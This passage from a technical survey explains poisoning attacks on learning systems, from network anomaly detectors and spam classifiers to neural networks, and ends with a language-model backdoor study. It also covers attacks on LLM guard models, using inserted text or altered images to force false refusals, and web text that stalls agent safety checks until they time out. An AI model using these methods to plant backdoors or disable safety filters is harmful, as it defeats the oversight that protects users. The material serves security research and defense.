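The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 43.6, although four of the five lie close together. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median. Here the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the MAD is 1. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve, which gives about 1.5 here. If the 100 becomes a million, the standard deviation rises to about 447,000 and the MAD stays the same.

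The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of the data an attacker must control to move it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and the standard deviation, because a single value is enough however many others there are. For the MAD it is 50%, the highest possible for any measure of spread. An attacker with a smaller share can still move the MAD, but only by a limited amount. For example, an attacker who controls two of five values and changes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 100, 1,000 raises the scaled MAD from 1.5 to 3.

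The way an attacker spreads his chaff over time therefore matters. Suppose that traffic on one link follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that the attacker can add 10 units per interval on average:

| How he sends the chaff | Standard deviation | Scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| No chaff | 10 | 10 |
| 100 units in one interval out of ten | 32 | 11 |
| 20 units in a random half of the intervals | 14 | 16 |

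Concentrated chaff inflates the variance most but hardly affects the median absolute deviation (MAD). Evenly spread chaff affects the MAD slightly more than it affects the standard deviation.

### How ANTIDOTE builds its model

ANTIDOTE follows the same outline as the PCA detector but replaces each estimate with a robust one:

1. Center the week's measurements on their spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean minimizes the total squared distance instead, so remote points pull on it harder.
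2. Find the direction in which the centered measurements have the largest MAD.
3. Remove that direction from the data, so that only variation at right angles to it remains, and return to step 2 until there are K directions.
4. Compute the squared residuals for the training week, and set the alarm threshold from their median and MAD.

Standard matrix methods give PCA its directions exactly, but nobody has an efficient exact method for step 2. ANTIDOTE uses an approximation called PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It starts with a direction that points along a single link and then tries mixing in each of the other links. If w is the best direction so far and e_j is the direction along link j, the candidates are

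cos(φ) · w + sin(φ) · e_j

for evenly spaced angles φ between −90° and 90°. PCA-GRID keeps the candidate with the largest MAD and moves on to the next link. After a pass through all the links it halves the range of angles and goes through them again. The Berkeley group had tried several methods of this kind against its own attacks. PCA-GRID resisted them best, so the results may flatter it a little.

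The threshold also needed replacing. The original detector sets it with the Q-statistic, which assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but the measured residuals had heavier tails, meaning that very large values occurred more often than a bell curve predicts. The Q-statistic still produced a reasonable threshold with ordinary PCA, but with PCA-GRID the threshold was far too low and would have flagged too much normal traffic. A likely reason is that PCA turns its directions toward the largest deviations, which keeps them out of the residual, while PCA-GRID leaves them there.

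ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and sets the threshold at

Q = m + b · ln(1 / 2β)

Here m is the median of the squared residuals, b is a multiple of their MAD, and β is the share of normal intervals that should trigger an alarm. When β is 0.001, the Laplace threshold lies about 9 unscaled MADs above the median, compared with 4.6 for a Gaussian. A few intervals of heavy chaff barely change m or b, so they cannot raise the threshold much.

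### How it compared with ordinary PCA

Nelson ran the chaff experiments on both detectors with the same two weeks of Abilene traffic. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than PCA, though he considered the difference insignificant. But ANTIDOTE lacked PCA's blind spot for floods between Chicago and Los Angeles.

With chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA. PCA missed 28% of floods when the locally informed attacker, who sees only the traffic at his own site, added enough chaff to raise average link traffic by 10%. Half of that is 14%, still nearly four times the share PCA missed without chaff.

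The ranking of the attackers also changed. The globally informed attacker, who knows all the traffic in advance, did the most damage to PCA and the least to ANTIDOTE. The uninformed attacker, who sends a fixed amount in roughly half the intervals, did about equally well against both. Nelson explained that this splits the data into two groups that are hard for any method of this type to reconcile. The last row of the table above shows the same effect on a single link. The damage was still small compared with what the better-informed attackers did to PCA.

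These figures depend on each detector's threshold. To compare the detectors across all thresholds, Nelson estimated the probability that a flood leaves a larger residual than a normal interval, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. ANTIDOTE was already ahead at 5% chaff. At 10%, it did better on most of the 144 flows, and both detectors were close to perfect on the rest. Above 20%, PCA approached 0.5, while ANTIDOTE had declined only slowly. Since this measure ignores the threshold, the gain must come mainly from the robust center and directions.

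At 10% chaff, an operator could still configure ANTIDOTE to catch most floods with few false alarms, but no PCA threshold kept both missed floods and false alarms acceptably low.

ANTIDOTE also outperformed PCA against the Boiling Frog attack, in which the chaff grows from week to week. After ten weeks of 2% weekly growth in the attacked links' traffic, PCA missed more than half the floods and ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. At 5% and 15% growth, ANTIDOTE's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell. As the chaff grew, ANTIDOTE discarded more of it as abnormal before retraining, eventually discarding most of it. Slow growth still worked better for the attacker. At 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE discarded only about 9% of the chaff, compared with PCA's 5%, and its miss rate rose slowly before it seemed to level off.

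### What the breakdown point does not cover

An attacker can exceed a traffic detector's 50% breakdown point at will by adding a little chaff to every interval of the training week. The same breakdown point would be a strong guarantee for a spam filter, because an attacker would have to send as much mail as everyone else combined to reach it.

Robust estimates protect against a minority of strange intervals. This limit matters most for the untested attack that would cause false alarms by making the training week unusually calm, because that attack slightly alters the whole week. Halving all the deviations on a link also halves their median absolute deviation. If most of the residual comes from that link, ANTIDOTE's threshold falls to about a quarter of its former value, much as the original detector's does.

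The experiments also favored ANTIDOTE because nobody designed an attack specifically for it. The globally informed attacker chose his chaff to defeat a detector that relies on variance. Nelson listed the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, but he thought it unlikely that any attack could ruin the detector completely, because it uses robust estimators.

A simple calculation suggests that an attacker could improve on the attacks tested. In the single-link example, suppose the attacker sends 20 units whenever traffic is above average, instead of at random. His budget is still 10 units per interval, but the scaled MAD rises to 25 or more, compared with 16 for random timing, and the standard deviation rises to 19. The attacker only needs to see the traffic at his own site. How well this would work on 54 links with many other flows is unknown.

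Robust detectors can also be slow to adjust when normal traffic changes. Suppose a large new customer connects on a Friday morning. By the end of Sunday, the new pattern fills three days of the training week, or 43% of the intervals. A detector that follows the majority will probably model the old pattern and raise alarms throughout the next week. If the operator discards flagged intervals before retraining, as in the Boiling Frog experiments, the detector may take even longer to adjust. RONI has a similar weakness with new kinds of spam.

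Nelson's results provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because he used two weeks of traffic that suited PCA and, for the longer tests, simulated traffic without drift. He thought ANTIDOTE might also work better than PCA during routing failures, which change traffic abruptly without an attacker, but he did not test this.

### How far an attacker can move an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analyzed a simpler detector more mathematically. The detector represents each item as a point, keeps the average of the points it has learned from, and raises an alarm when a new point lies farther than a fixed distance from that average. Otherwise, it accepts the point and updates the average. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular attack that now lies outside the accepted region does best by sending points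 at the edge of the region, in the direction of that attack, to move the average toward it.

How quickly it follows depends on the detector's memory. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, each new point counts for less than the last. After i attack points, the center has moved by at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where D is the distance in radii. Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially with distance in this case. But a detector that never forgets cannot keep up with changing traffic. If it keeps only n points and replaces an old one with each new one, the center moves steadily, and D = i/n. Starting from 1,000 points, moving the center by five radii takes at least 147,000 attack points with unlimited memory and only 5,000 with a fixed one. Discarding the old point nearest to the new one might seem safer, since it preserves variety, but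 the attack still advances at a steady rate. With data of many dimensions, it can advance faster than under the simpler rules.

These results assume that the attacker sends everything the detector learns from. If legitimate traffic continues, it pulls the center back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the training points. On average, his points push the center forward by ν/n radii per step, and the legitimate points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

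D = ν / (1 − ν)

The attacker's share of the traffic limits the expected shift of the center, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the center by at most about 0.05 radii, with 20% by 0.25, and with half by one full radius. A longer memory slows the attack but does not change the limit.

Kloft and Laskov's detector uses an ordinary mean as its center, and the mean has a breakdown point of zero. However, no single point can move the center far, because the detector rejects points outside a set radius. They kept the radius fixed because an attacker could also poison a radius learned from the data.

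The formula also assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate points. As the center moves, some of them may fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects them, they stop pulling it back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov proposed halting the updates and restoring a safe earlier state once the share of rejected legitimate points exceeds a limit α. The maximum expected shift then becomes

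D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

The test of the theory used web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 20 real exploits as the attacks to be hidden. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. The formula predicted that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. Simulations for the nearest and farthest exploits agreed closely with this. The nearest got through when the attacker supplied 6% of the training points but not at 4.5%, and the farthest got through at 16% but not at 14%.

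How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov thought it could be impractical on a very busy one, but on a site that receives 1,000 legitimate requests a day, it takes fewer than 180 extra requests a day. The theory assumes that the average of legitimate traffic stays the same, so drift toward the attack would make the attacker's work easier.

Kloft and Laskov did not study attacks that aim to cause false alarms. Their limit on how far the center can move applies in every direction, so it should also restrict an attacker who pushes the center away from legitimate traffic to get that traffic blocked. Their false-alarm limit has a drawback. They warned that setting it too low would almost permanently stop the detector from learning. An attacker who could trigger the limit on purpose might do the same, leaving the operator with a detector that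 no longer keeps up with normal traffic.

In 2008, Cretu and colleagues proposed a defense that trains many small models on separate parts of the traffic and discards training data that some of them classify as abnormal. This can remove small amounts of attack traffic that got into the data by accident. Kloft and Laskov objected that an attacker who knows the small models can send points that all of them classify as normal.

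### Neural detectors in industrial plants

Later work moved from averages and straight-line directions to neural networks. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. After training on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs similar readings well, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. Such detectors may need to keep learning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) gives the example of an industrial boiler model that operators retrain because irregular feeding changes how the process behaves. The paper considers an attacker who wants to alter the physical process in a plant whose detector learns this way.

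*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) presents algorithms that generate poisoned readings for an autoencoder anomaly detector that trains while it runs. The poisoned readings could make the detector miss only a few types and sizes of later attack. On SWaT, a widely used dataset recorded at a water-treatment testbed, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

This is encouraging for operators, but ten attacks on one plant are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of possible attacks, ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. A better poisoning algorithm might also succeed. Kravchik and Shabtai tried to make the detector miss attacks, so their results do not show whether poisoning could make it raise false alarms during normal operation.

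## Indiscriminate poisoning of later classifiers and neural networks

Researchers devised the dictionary, allergy and chaff attacks by hand, basing each on how a particular system learned. Since 2012 they have mostly used algorithms to adjust the poison so that it does as much harm as possible. These later attacks are indiscriminate because they are meant to raise a classifier's error on new items in general. Most experiments count false positives and false negatives together, so they measure lost accuracy rather than blocked mail.

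### Computing the poison

The attacker's problem has two levels. He chooses the poison and the operator then trains on it, so to judge any choice he has to predict the result of that training. In symbols, he looks for

max over D_p of L(D_v, w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(D_c ∪ D_p, w)

D_c is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, and D_v is a separate set of clean examples. L is the loss, and w is the model's parameters, the values learned in training. The operator trains the model to minimize the loss on D_c and D_p combined, while the attacker chooses D_p to maximize the trained model's loss on D_v.

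Battista Biggio, together with Nelson of the Berkeley group and Laskov, solved a version of this problem in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. It gives each item x a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. With labels y of +1 and −1, the attacker looks for the single training point x_c that maximizes

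Σ max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

over the examples in D_v, where f is the SVM trained with x_c included. The search goes as follows:

1. Copy an example of the class to be harmed and give it the wrong label.
2. Train the SVM with this point in the training set.
3. Calculate how a small change in each feature of the point would alter the loss on D_v.
4. Move the point a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
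5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the gain becomes negligible.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because the point affects the loss only through the boundary that the SVM learns. That boundary depends on a few nearby training examples, the support vectors, and shifts smoothly as long as the same examples remain support vectors. The attacker can therefore compute the effect of every feature by solving one set of linear equations, without retraining the SVM for each.

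The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. With 100 training images, one computed point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs the paper shows. A 7 labeled 1 gradually straightened at the bottom until it looked more like a 1. Results varied a lot between runs, as expected with so few training images. The SVM had no defense against outliers.

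The attack also needs a wrong label. By the paper's own account, this is a serious limit against a spam filter, because an attacker can send any message but can't guarantee how users will label it. The dictionary attack works with correct labels.

### A ceiling on the damage

Data sanitization, the removal of suspicious examples before training, stops many computed attacks because a point that strongly shifts the decision boundary often lies far from all the others. But a defense that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an upper bound on the damage that any poisoning attack could do despite a given defense.

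Their defender keeps only the examples inside a permitted region F. Training picks the model with the smallest total loss, so that total cannot exceed the total for any other model θ one cares to name. The poison does most harm to θ if every poisoned example sits at the worst spot in F. With n clean examples and ε poisoned examples for each clean one, this gives the ceiling

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ε · max over F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

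where the sum runs over the clean data. A computer then searches for the θ that makes the ceiling lowest. The result is approximate, since it assumes that new items resemble the clean training data and that the defense removes little of importance from them.

The defender in the main tests discards examples that lie too far from the center of their class, or too far from it along the line joining the two centers. The datasets were the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, pictures of dogs and fish, and film reviews from the website IMDB. The table gives the share of new items that the SVM got wrong:

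| Data and amount of poison | No poison | Defender knows the true centers | Defender computes the centers from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30% | 1% | at most 4% in attacks, ceiling 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish, 30% | 1% | at most 4% in attacks, ceiling 10% | 22% |
| Film reviews, 3% | 12% | 23% | – |

(The percentages of poison are relative to the clean data, so 30% makes up 23% of the training set.)

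No real defender knows the true centers, and computing them from the received data gives the attacker a second target. Poison shifts a center, which turns the line between the two centers, and the attacker can then place points far outside the region that clean data would have permitted. Even with this weaker defense, Steinhardt and colleagues could certify both image datasets against up to 5% poison, which is more than most outsiders could supply.

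Text was much easier to attack. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the two classes lie close together. Even a defender who knows the class centers exactly has to accept a wide variety of reviews. The ceiling helps designers compare defenses, but an operator can't use it to protect a running filter because calculating it requires clean data.

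### Poison that passes the checks

The same three researchers then designed attacks specifically to get past sanitization. They posted *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2022. They tested each attack against five defenses, which discard the 5% of examples in each class that

- lie farthest from the center of the class;
- lie farthest from it along the line between the two centers;
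- fit worst with a first model trained on all the data;
- depart most from the few directions in which the data mainly vary, much like the PCA detector's residual;
- lie farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

The spam test used 4,137 training messages from the Enron collection and an SVM trained on word counts. Adding 3% poison, or about 124 messages, raised the error from 3% to as much as 24%, whichever defense the operator chose. Each defense discards more than 200 messages, enough to remove all the poison if it discarded the right ones.

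| Attack | Error on Enron mail with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack improves on the 2012 gradient search. In the other two attacks, the attacker first chooses a bad model, then looks for poisoned data that makes the operator's training produce it. On the film reviews, the min-max attack raised the error from 12% to 29%.

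About 30% of the Enron training mail is spam. If new mail has the same mix, a filter that let everything through would be wrong about 30% of the time, so one that is wrong 24% of the time is close to useless. But the 24% includes missed spam as well as blocked legitimate mail, so it does not show how much legitimate mail the filter would block.

### How poison can look normal

A message's distance from the average depends on how many words it contains and hardly at all on which ones. A message with 100 uncommon words, each used once, lies about 10 units away (the square root of 100), even if an attacker chose those words for their effect on the filter. A dictionary message of 90,000 words would lie about 300 units away, so this defense would discard it.

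Rules that look for isolated examples fail for another reason. An attacker can send several nearly identical messages, so that each has close neighbors even if the whole group lies far from other mail. In principle, grouping the poison this way doesn't weaken the attack. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that, against a two-class SVM and a fixed convex permitted region (one without dents or holes), copies of two points, one per class, can do as much damage as any more varied set of the same size. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

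The min-max and KKT attacks are built to evade a defense that discards whatever the model fits badly. They start from what the paper calls decoy parameters, which define a model that makes many errors on new data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then chooses poison that the decoy fits well. If the attack succeeds, the operator's first model ends up close to the decoy, and the poisoned messages look like good examples of their class.

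Training stops at the decoy if the pulls of the clean and poisoned examples cancel:

Σ ∇ℓ(θ; clean examples) + Σ ∇ℓ(θ; poisoned examples) = 0

Each gradient ∇ℓ measures how strongly, and in which direction, an example pulls the parameters θ. With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the average poisoned example has to pull about 33 times as hard as the clean data's average net pull. This is feasible if the clean data pull only weakly against the decoy. They pull back harder as the attacker aims for greater distortion of the model.

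Operators often use regularization, which limits the size of a model's parameters, so that no single example can influence the model much. In attacks on the defense based on distance from the center, more regularization generally made the Enron results worse. A tightly limited model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean mail, so it loses accuracy on the clean mail.

These figures assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test messages and the training procedure, and who also chooses the labels. Discarding badly fitting examples reduced the damage considerably when the operator used a different training procedure from the one the attacker expected. The influence attack, which greatly raised the error on Enron mail, had no appreciable effect on the digits. A spammer who can't see his victim's mail or choose its labels should expect to do less damage than the table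 suggests.

### What neural networks lose

Random label errors give a rough idea of how much bad data affects different classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave wrong labels to 5–20% of 8,000 training images of digits or clothing. Two linear classifiers lost between 2 and 7 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. A linear classifier has only one boundary between two classes, so moving it to fit a few bad examples affects many good ones, whereas a forest can treat a bad example as a local exception. The study used a single random seed, so small differences between its figures mean little.

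Neural networks are flexible too, but random labels may underestimate what a deliberate attacker can do. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, computed the poison with a second network that turns ordinary training images into harmful ones. It produces all of them together and leaves their labels unchanged. After each adjustment to this network, the victim's model takes 20 training steps, and the next adjustment takes into account how that model would respond. The table shows the results with 3% poison, on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes:

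| Data | Model | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression (linear) | 92.35% | 89.56% | 36% |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 96.54% | 77% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% | 128% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 65.15% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, a deeper network | 94.95% | 89.41% | 110% |

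The last column is calculated from the other two. ResNet-18 makes twice as many mistakes as before, which would matter to anyone who relied on it. But it still classifies nine pictures in ten correctly, so no operator would think it was broken. Earlier methods did far less damage. One of them needed 2,153 hours of computing to lower the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.09 points, while the new attack lowered it by 1.11 points in 75 hours.

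The size of the training set also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks with the poison fixed at 3% and found that they did less harm as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned examples grew with it. Results from 100 or 1,000 training images therefore exaggerate the danger to systems trained on more data. A larger network gives less protection than a larger training set. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the smaller network.

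For a very large model, the attacker's main difficulty is the amount of poison needed. To make up 3% of a billion training documents, he would have to place about 30 million. He would also have to compute their effect on a model that is expensive to train even once. Lu, Kamath and Yu proved in 2023 that reaching a given set of bad parameters requires a minimum proportion of poison, which rises with the resistance of the clean data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use that bound in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* to estimate how hard it is to change a model's answer for a single item.

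Such a targeted attack requires much less. In each of 900 attacks on pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues altered 1% of the training images to try to make the model assign one picture to a class of the attacker's choice. They succeeded 79% of the time on average, but more than half of the attacks worked in every trial and about a sixth worked in fewer than 40% of trials. Pictures that a clean model already classified consistently during training were harder to change. The attacker knew the training data and the design of the network, but had to change the model's answer for only one picture.

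### Federated learning

An attacker who controls a client in federated learning can skip the poisoned examples and send the server an arbitrary model update. If the server simply averages the updates it receives, a single enormous one is enough to ruin the model.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that many experiments let the attacker control a far larger share of clients than would be possible in a commercial system with millions of them. They considered a share of at most 0.1% realistic. They found that simple defenses requiring few resources kept indiscriminate attacks from doing much harm at that level.

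One such defense scales down any client's change that exceeds a fixed length. If 0.1% of the clients in a round are malicious, they can move the average by at most 0.1% of that length. They can push in the same direction every round, but the honest clients pull the model back, much as legitimate traffic pulls back the center of Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector. This protection is weaker in a small federation. If one of ten hospitals is dishonest, 10% of the clients are malicious, a hundred times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic for a large service.

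### The 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a poisoning attack on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not reliably enough.

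The researchers called this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor attack, not an indiscriminate one, because the models wrote normally unless the trigger appeared in the prompt. In a backdoor attack, poisoning trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a signal the attacker chose. Khan and Abusaqer found the same pattern on a small scale. After they put a white square on 5% of the training images and relabeled them, their classifiers assigned at least 96% of new images with the square to the attacker's class, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point.

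A fixed number of poisoned documents probably suffices because clean text does not contain the trigger, so no amount of it teaches the model what should normally follow the trigger. Similarly, in SpamBayes, a few appearances in spam give a new word a high score, however much other mail the filter has seen. To spoil a model's answers to ordinary questions, the poison would have to outweigh everything the clean text teaches about them.

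The trigger could still cause a wider failure if the attacker got it into other people's prompts, for example by hiding it in web pages that many users ask the model to summarize. The attack would then deny service only on those pages.

### The other meaning of "availability attack"

Many papers since 2021 use "availability attack" for a different procedure, which alters the whole training set. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the term as another name for indiscriminate attacks, and count among them the "unlearnable examples" that people publish to stop others from training on their data. The maker of such a dataset adds a small change σ, too faint to notice, to every picture x and keeps the label y. His problem looks almost the same as the poisoner's:

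max over D_p of L(D_v, w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(D_p, w)

with D_p = {(x + σ, y)} for all the pictures. The clean data D_c have disappeared from the training step, so no clean examples pull the model back. A common explanation for the effect is that the added patterns are easier to learn than the contents of the pictures. A network learns to recognize the patterns, does well on the altered data, and then fails on ordinary pictures, which lack them.

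A spammer can only add messages to the victim's collection, not alter the ones already there. Lu and colleagues point out that an outsider would first have to break into the database to do that, but the owner of the data can alter all of it before publication. The large losses of accuracy reported in this literature are therefore weak evidence about a filter whose operator mixes an attacker's examples with honest ones.

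Zhu and colleagues describe a company that wants to share video frames from car cameras with researchers while keeping unlicensed users from training on them. The company publishes altered frames, which should produce a poor model if someone trains on them, and gives approved laboratories a secret key. With the key, a laboratory can detect a watermark that reveals the alteration, since it could otherwise train on the altered frames by mistake. It can then run the company's program to remove the harmful patterns.

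The protection may not last. Lu and colleagues cite criticism that unlearnable examples offer "a false sense of security". The owner has to choose the patterns before knowing how others will train, and can't change pictures that they have already downloaded. A later training method that ignored the patterns would make the whole collection usable again.

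## False alarms and stalled checks in the safety filters around language models

A guard model is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Each version of Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, is itself a language model that takes a request and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". An operator can put a guard in front of any chatbot and change the guard's policy without retraining the chatbot. For users, a guard works much like a spam filter, except that a false positive results in a refusal instead of a hidden message.

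Some operators also retrain their guards on the attacks they see. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how to do this with only a few examples of a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to help with something it should refuse. Another language model writes variations of each example, and the operator trains the guard to classify these as unsafe and ordinary requests as safe. This method stopped more jailbreaks than the four other quick responses they tried and affected harmless requests the least. According to Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards, and OpenAI has proposed something similar.

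Retraining can make a guard too strict, so Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Huang and colleagues note that nobody can deploy a guard with a high false positive rate, and that raising the threshold to avoid false alarms lets more jailbreaks through. The operator of the worm-signature generator Polygraph also had to choose between false alarms and missed attacks, and in both cases the attacker benefits from either choice.

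### Making a trained guard reject harmless requests

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues knew of few attacks that deny service by exploiting a filter that has finished training. Guard models are vulnerable to several such attacks. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) looked for short pieces of text that make a guard model reject any request containing them. They assumed the attacker can insert this text into other people's requests. Many programs put the user's question into a stored template before sending it, so the attacker could do this by tampering with the template or persuading users to adopt one that contains the text.

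With full access to a guard's parameters, a computer can search for text that makes the guard more likely to answer "unsafe". The researchers tested such text, which averaged between 34 and 56 characters, on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each guard rejected for each position of the text.

| Guard | Text at the end | Text at the beginning | Text at a random place |
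|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 68% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 94% | 84% |

Each version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the one before. Excluding a list of toxic words from the inserted text made little difference on Llama Guard 3, which still rejected 98% of requests when the text was placed at the end. Longer requests were harder to block.

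An attacker without access to the parameters did less well. Zhang and colleagues got Llama Guard 3 to reject 85% of requests by sending queries and watching the answers, but the chatbot GPT-4o refused at most 16%. Text computed for Llama Guard 3 caused refusals for 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2 and fewer than 1% of those to GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that better reasoning makes GPT-4o less sensitive to meaningless text. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o had no separate guard in these tests, so a success meant that the chatbot itself declined to answer.

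The attacker also needs to be able to change files on the user's computer, and somebody with that access has simpler ways to cut the user off. Zhang and colleagues reply that a bad template is harder to notice than a program that stops working. But once the user notices that nearly every request fails, they can solve the problem by deleting a line from the template.

An attacker can use pictures to trigger false alarms for strangers without touching their software. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) slightly altered ordinary photographs so that a guard that reads both images and text would treat them like violent or sexual ones. The attacker posts the photographs online, and people who later use them in a request get a refusal. The alteration has to work with any question because the attacker can't know what people will ask.

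Between 76% and 86% of the altered pictures led to a refusal in tests on four open guards with questions the attacker had not seen. Almost none did before alteration, partly because Shi and colleagues had selected pictures and questions that the guards accepted. In these tests, the attacker could change each color value by up to about 6% of its range. With half that limit, the rates were between 70% and 81%. The researchers judged the alterations invisible based on sample pictures and a computed similarity score.

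The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. When the attacker aimed for violent crime, Llama Guard's image version gave that label to about 80% of the altered pictures, and it did the same for sex crimes. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations might then punish users for sharing holiday photographs.

But pictures made for one guard caused false alarms on fewer than 4% of attempts against the others. Shi and colleagues see this as useful to a company that wants to disrupt a rival without harming itself. The attacker therefore has to know which guard the rival uses and have a copy of it, so services that keep their guards private can't be attacked this way. Even when the attack is possible, it affects only people who happen to pick up one of the altered pictures.

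The defenses in these tests either were weak or made the guard unusable. Standard image compression lowered the attack's success rate against the image version of Llama Guard from 78% to 71%, and smoothing the picture lowered it to 61%. Against inserted text, Zhang and colleagues tried changing requests at random and adding a protective prompt. Each reduced the number of false alarms from the attack but left the guard catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagging more than 10% of normal ones.

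### Guards that take too long to decide

Language models increasingly work as agents that browse websites, edit files and run programs for a user. A simple classifier may miss an attack that only makes sense in context, so some operators use a guard that reads the whole situation and writes an analysis before giving its verdict. The agent has to wait for the verdict before each action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that text on a web page or in a file can make this analysis extremely long.

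The attack text resembles the safety analysis that the guard normally writes, and the guard continues it at length. Puzzles and other distractions from earlier research have little effect because a guard treats them as material to inspect. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six older methods lengthened the analysis by at most 20%, while the new text made it 28 times as long.

Zhou and colleagues developed their text on one open guard model and then tried it on seven others, including commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The text made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long across all eight. They describe this as an increase in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the table behind the figures counts characters. Unlike the altered pictures, the text does not depend much on which model the victim uses, and the attacker needs no access to that model.

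In the paper's worst case, a single check in a system of several cooperating agents took more than 12 minutes instead of about 5 seconds, a 148-fold delay. Checks of the same kind took 8 times as long on average, but only 1.6 times as long on average when the text arrived in the user's own instructions. The worst cases still matter more than usual here because several agents may share one guard. While the guard was checking a poisoned document, other agents waited around two minutes for their turn, and the whole system completed 23% less work.

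Barreno and colleagues sketched a similar attack on spam filters in 2010, in which an attacker sends images that take a long time to analyze and so delays ordinary mail. Mail can usually arrive late without much harm, but an agent that needs the filter's verdict before every click may become too slow to use.

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but the operator then has to decide what happens when a check exceeds it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an agent that carried out ten tasks in a web shop they had built. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks and each check took 1.3 seconds. With hidden text on the site and no time limit, the agent completed four tasks and checks took 35 seconds on average.

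They then limited each check to 30 seconds. When the system blocked every action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When it allowed those actions, the agent completed six tasks, and in one of them it submitted a payment although ten of its checks had timed out. With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks are too small to mean much. The blocked and unchecked actions are clearer evidence that a time limit turns delays into false positives or lets actions through without review.

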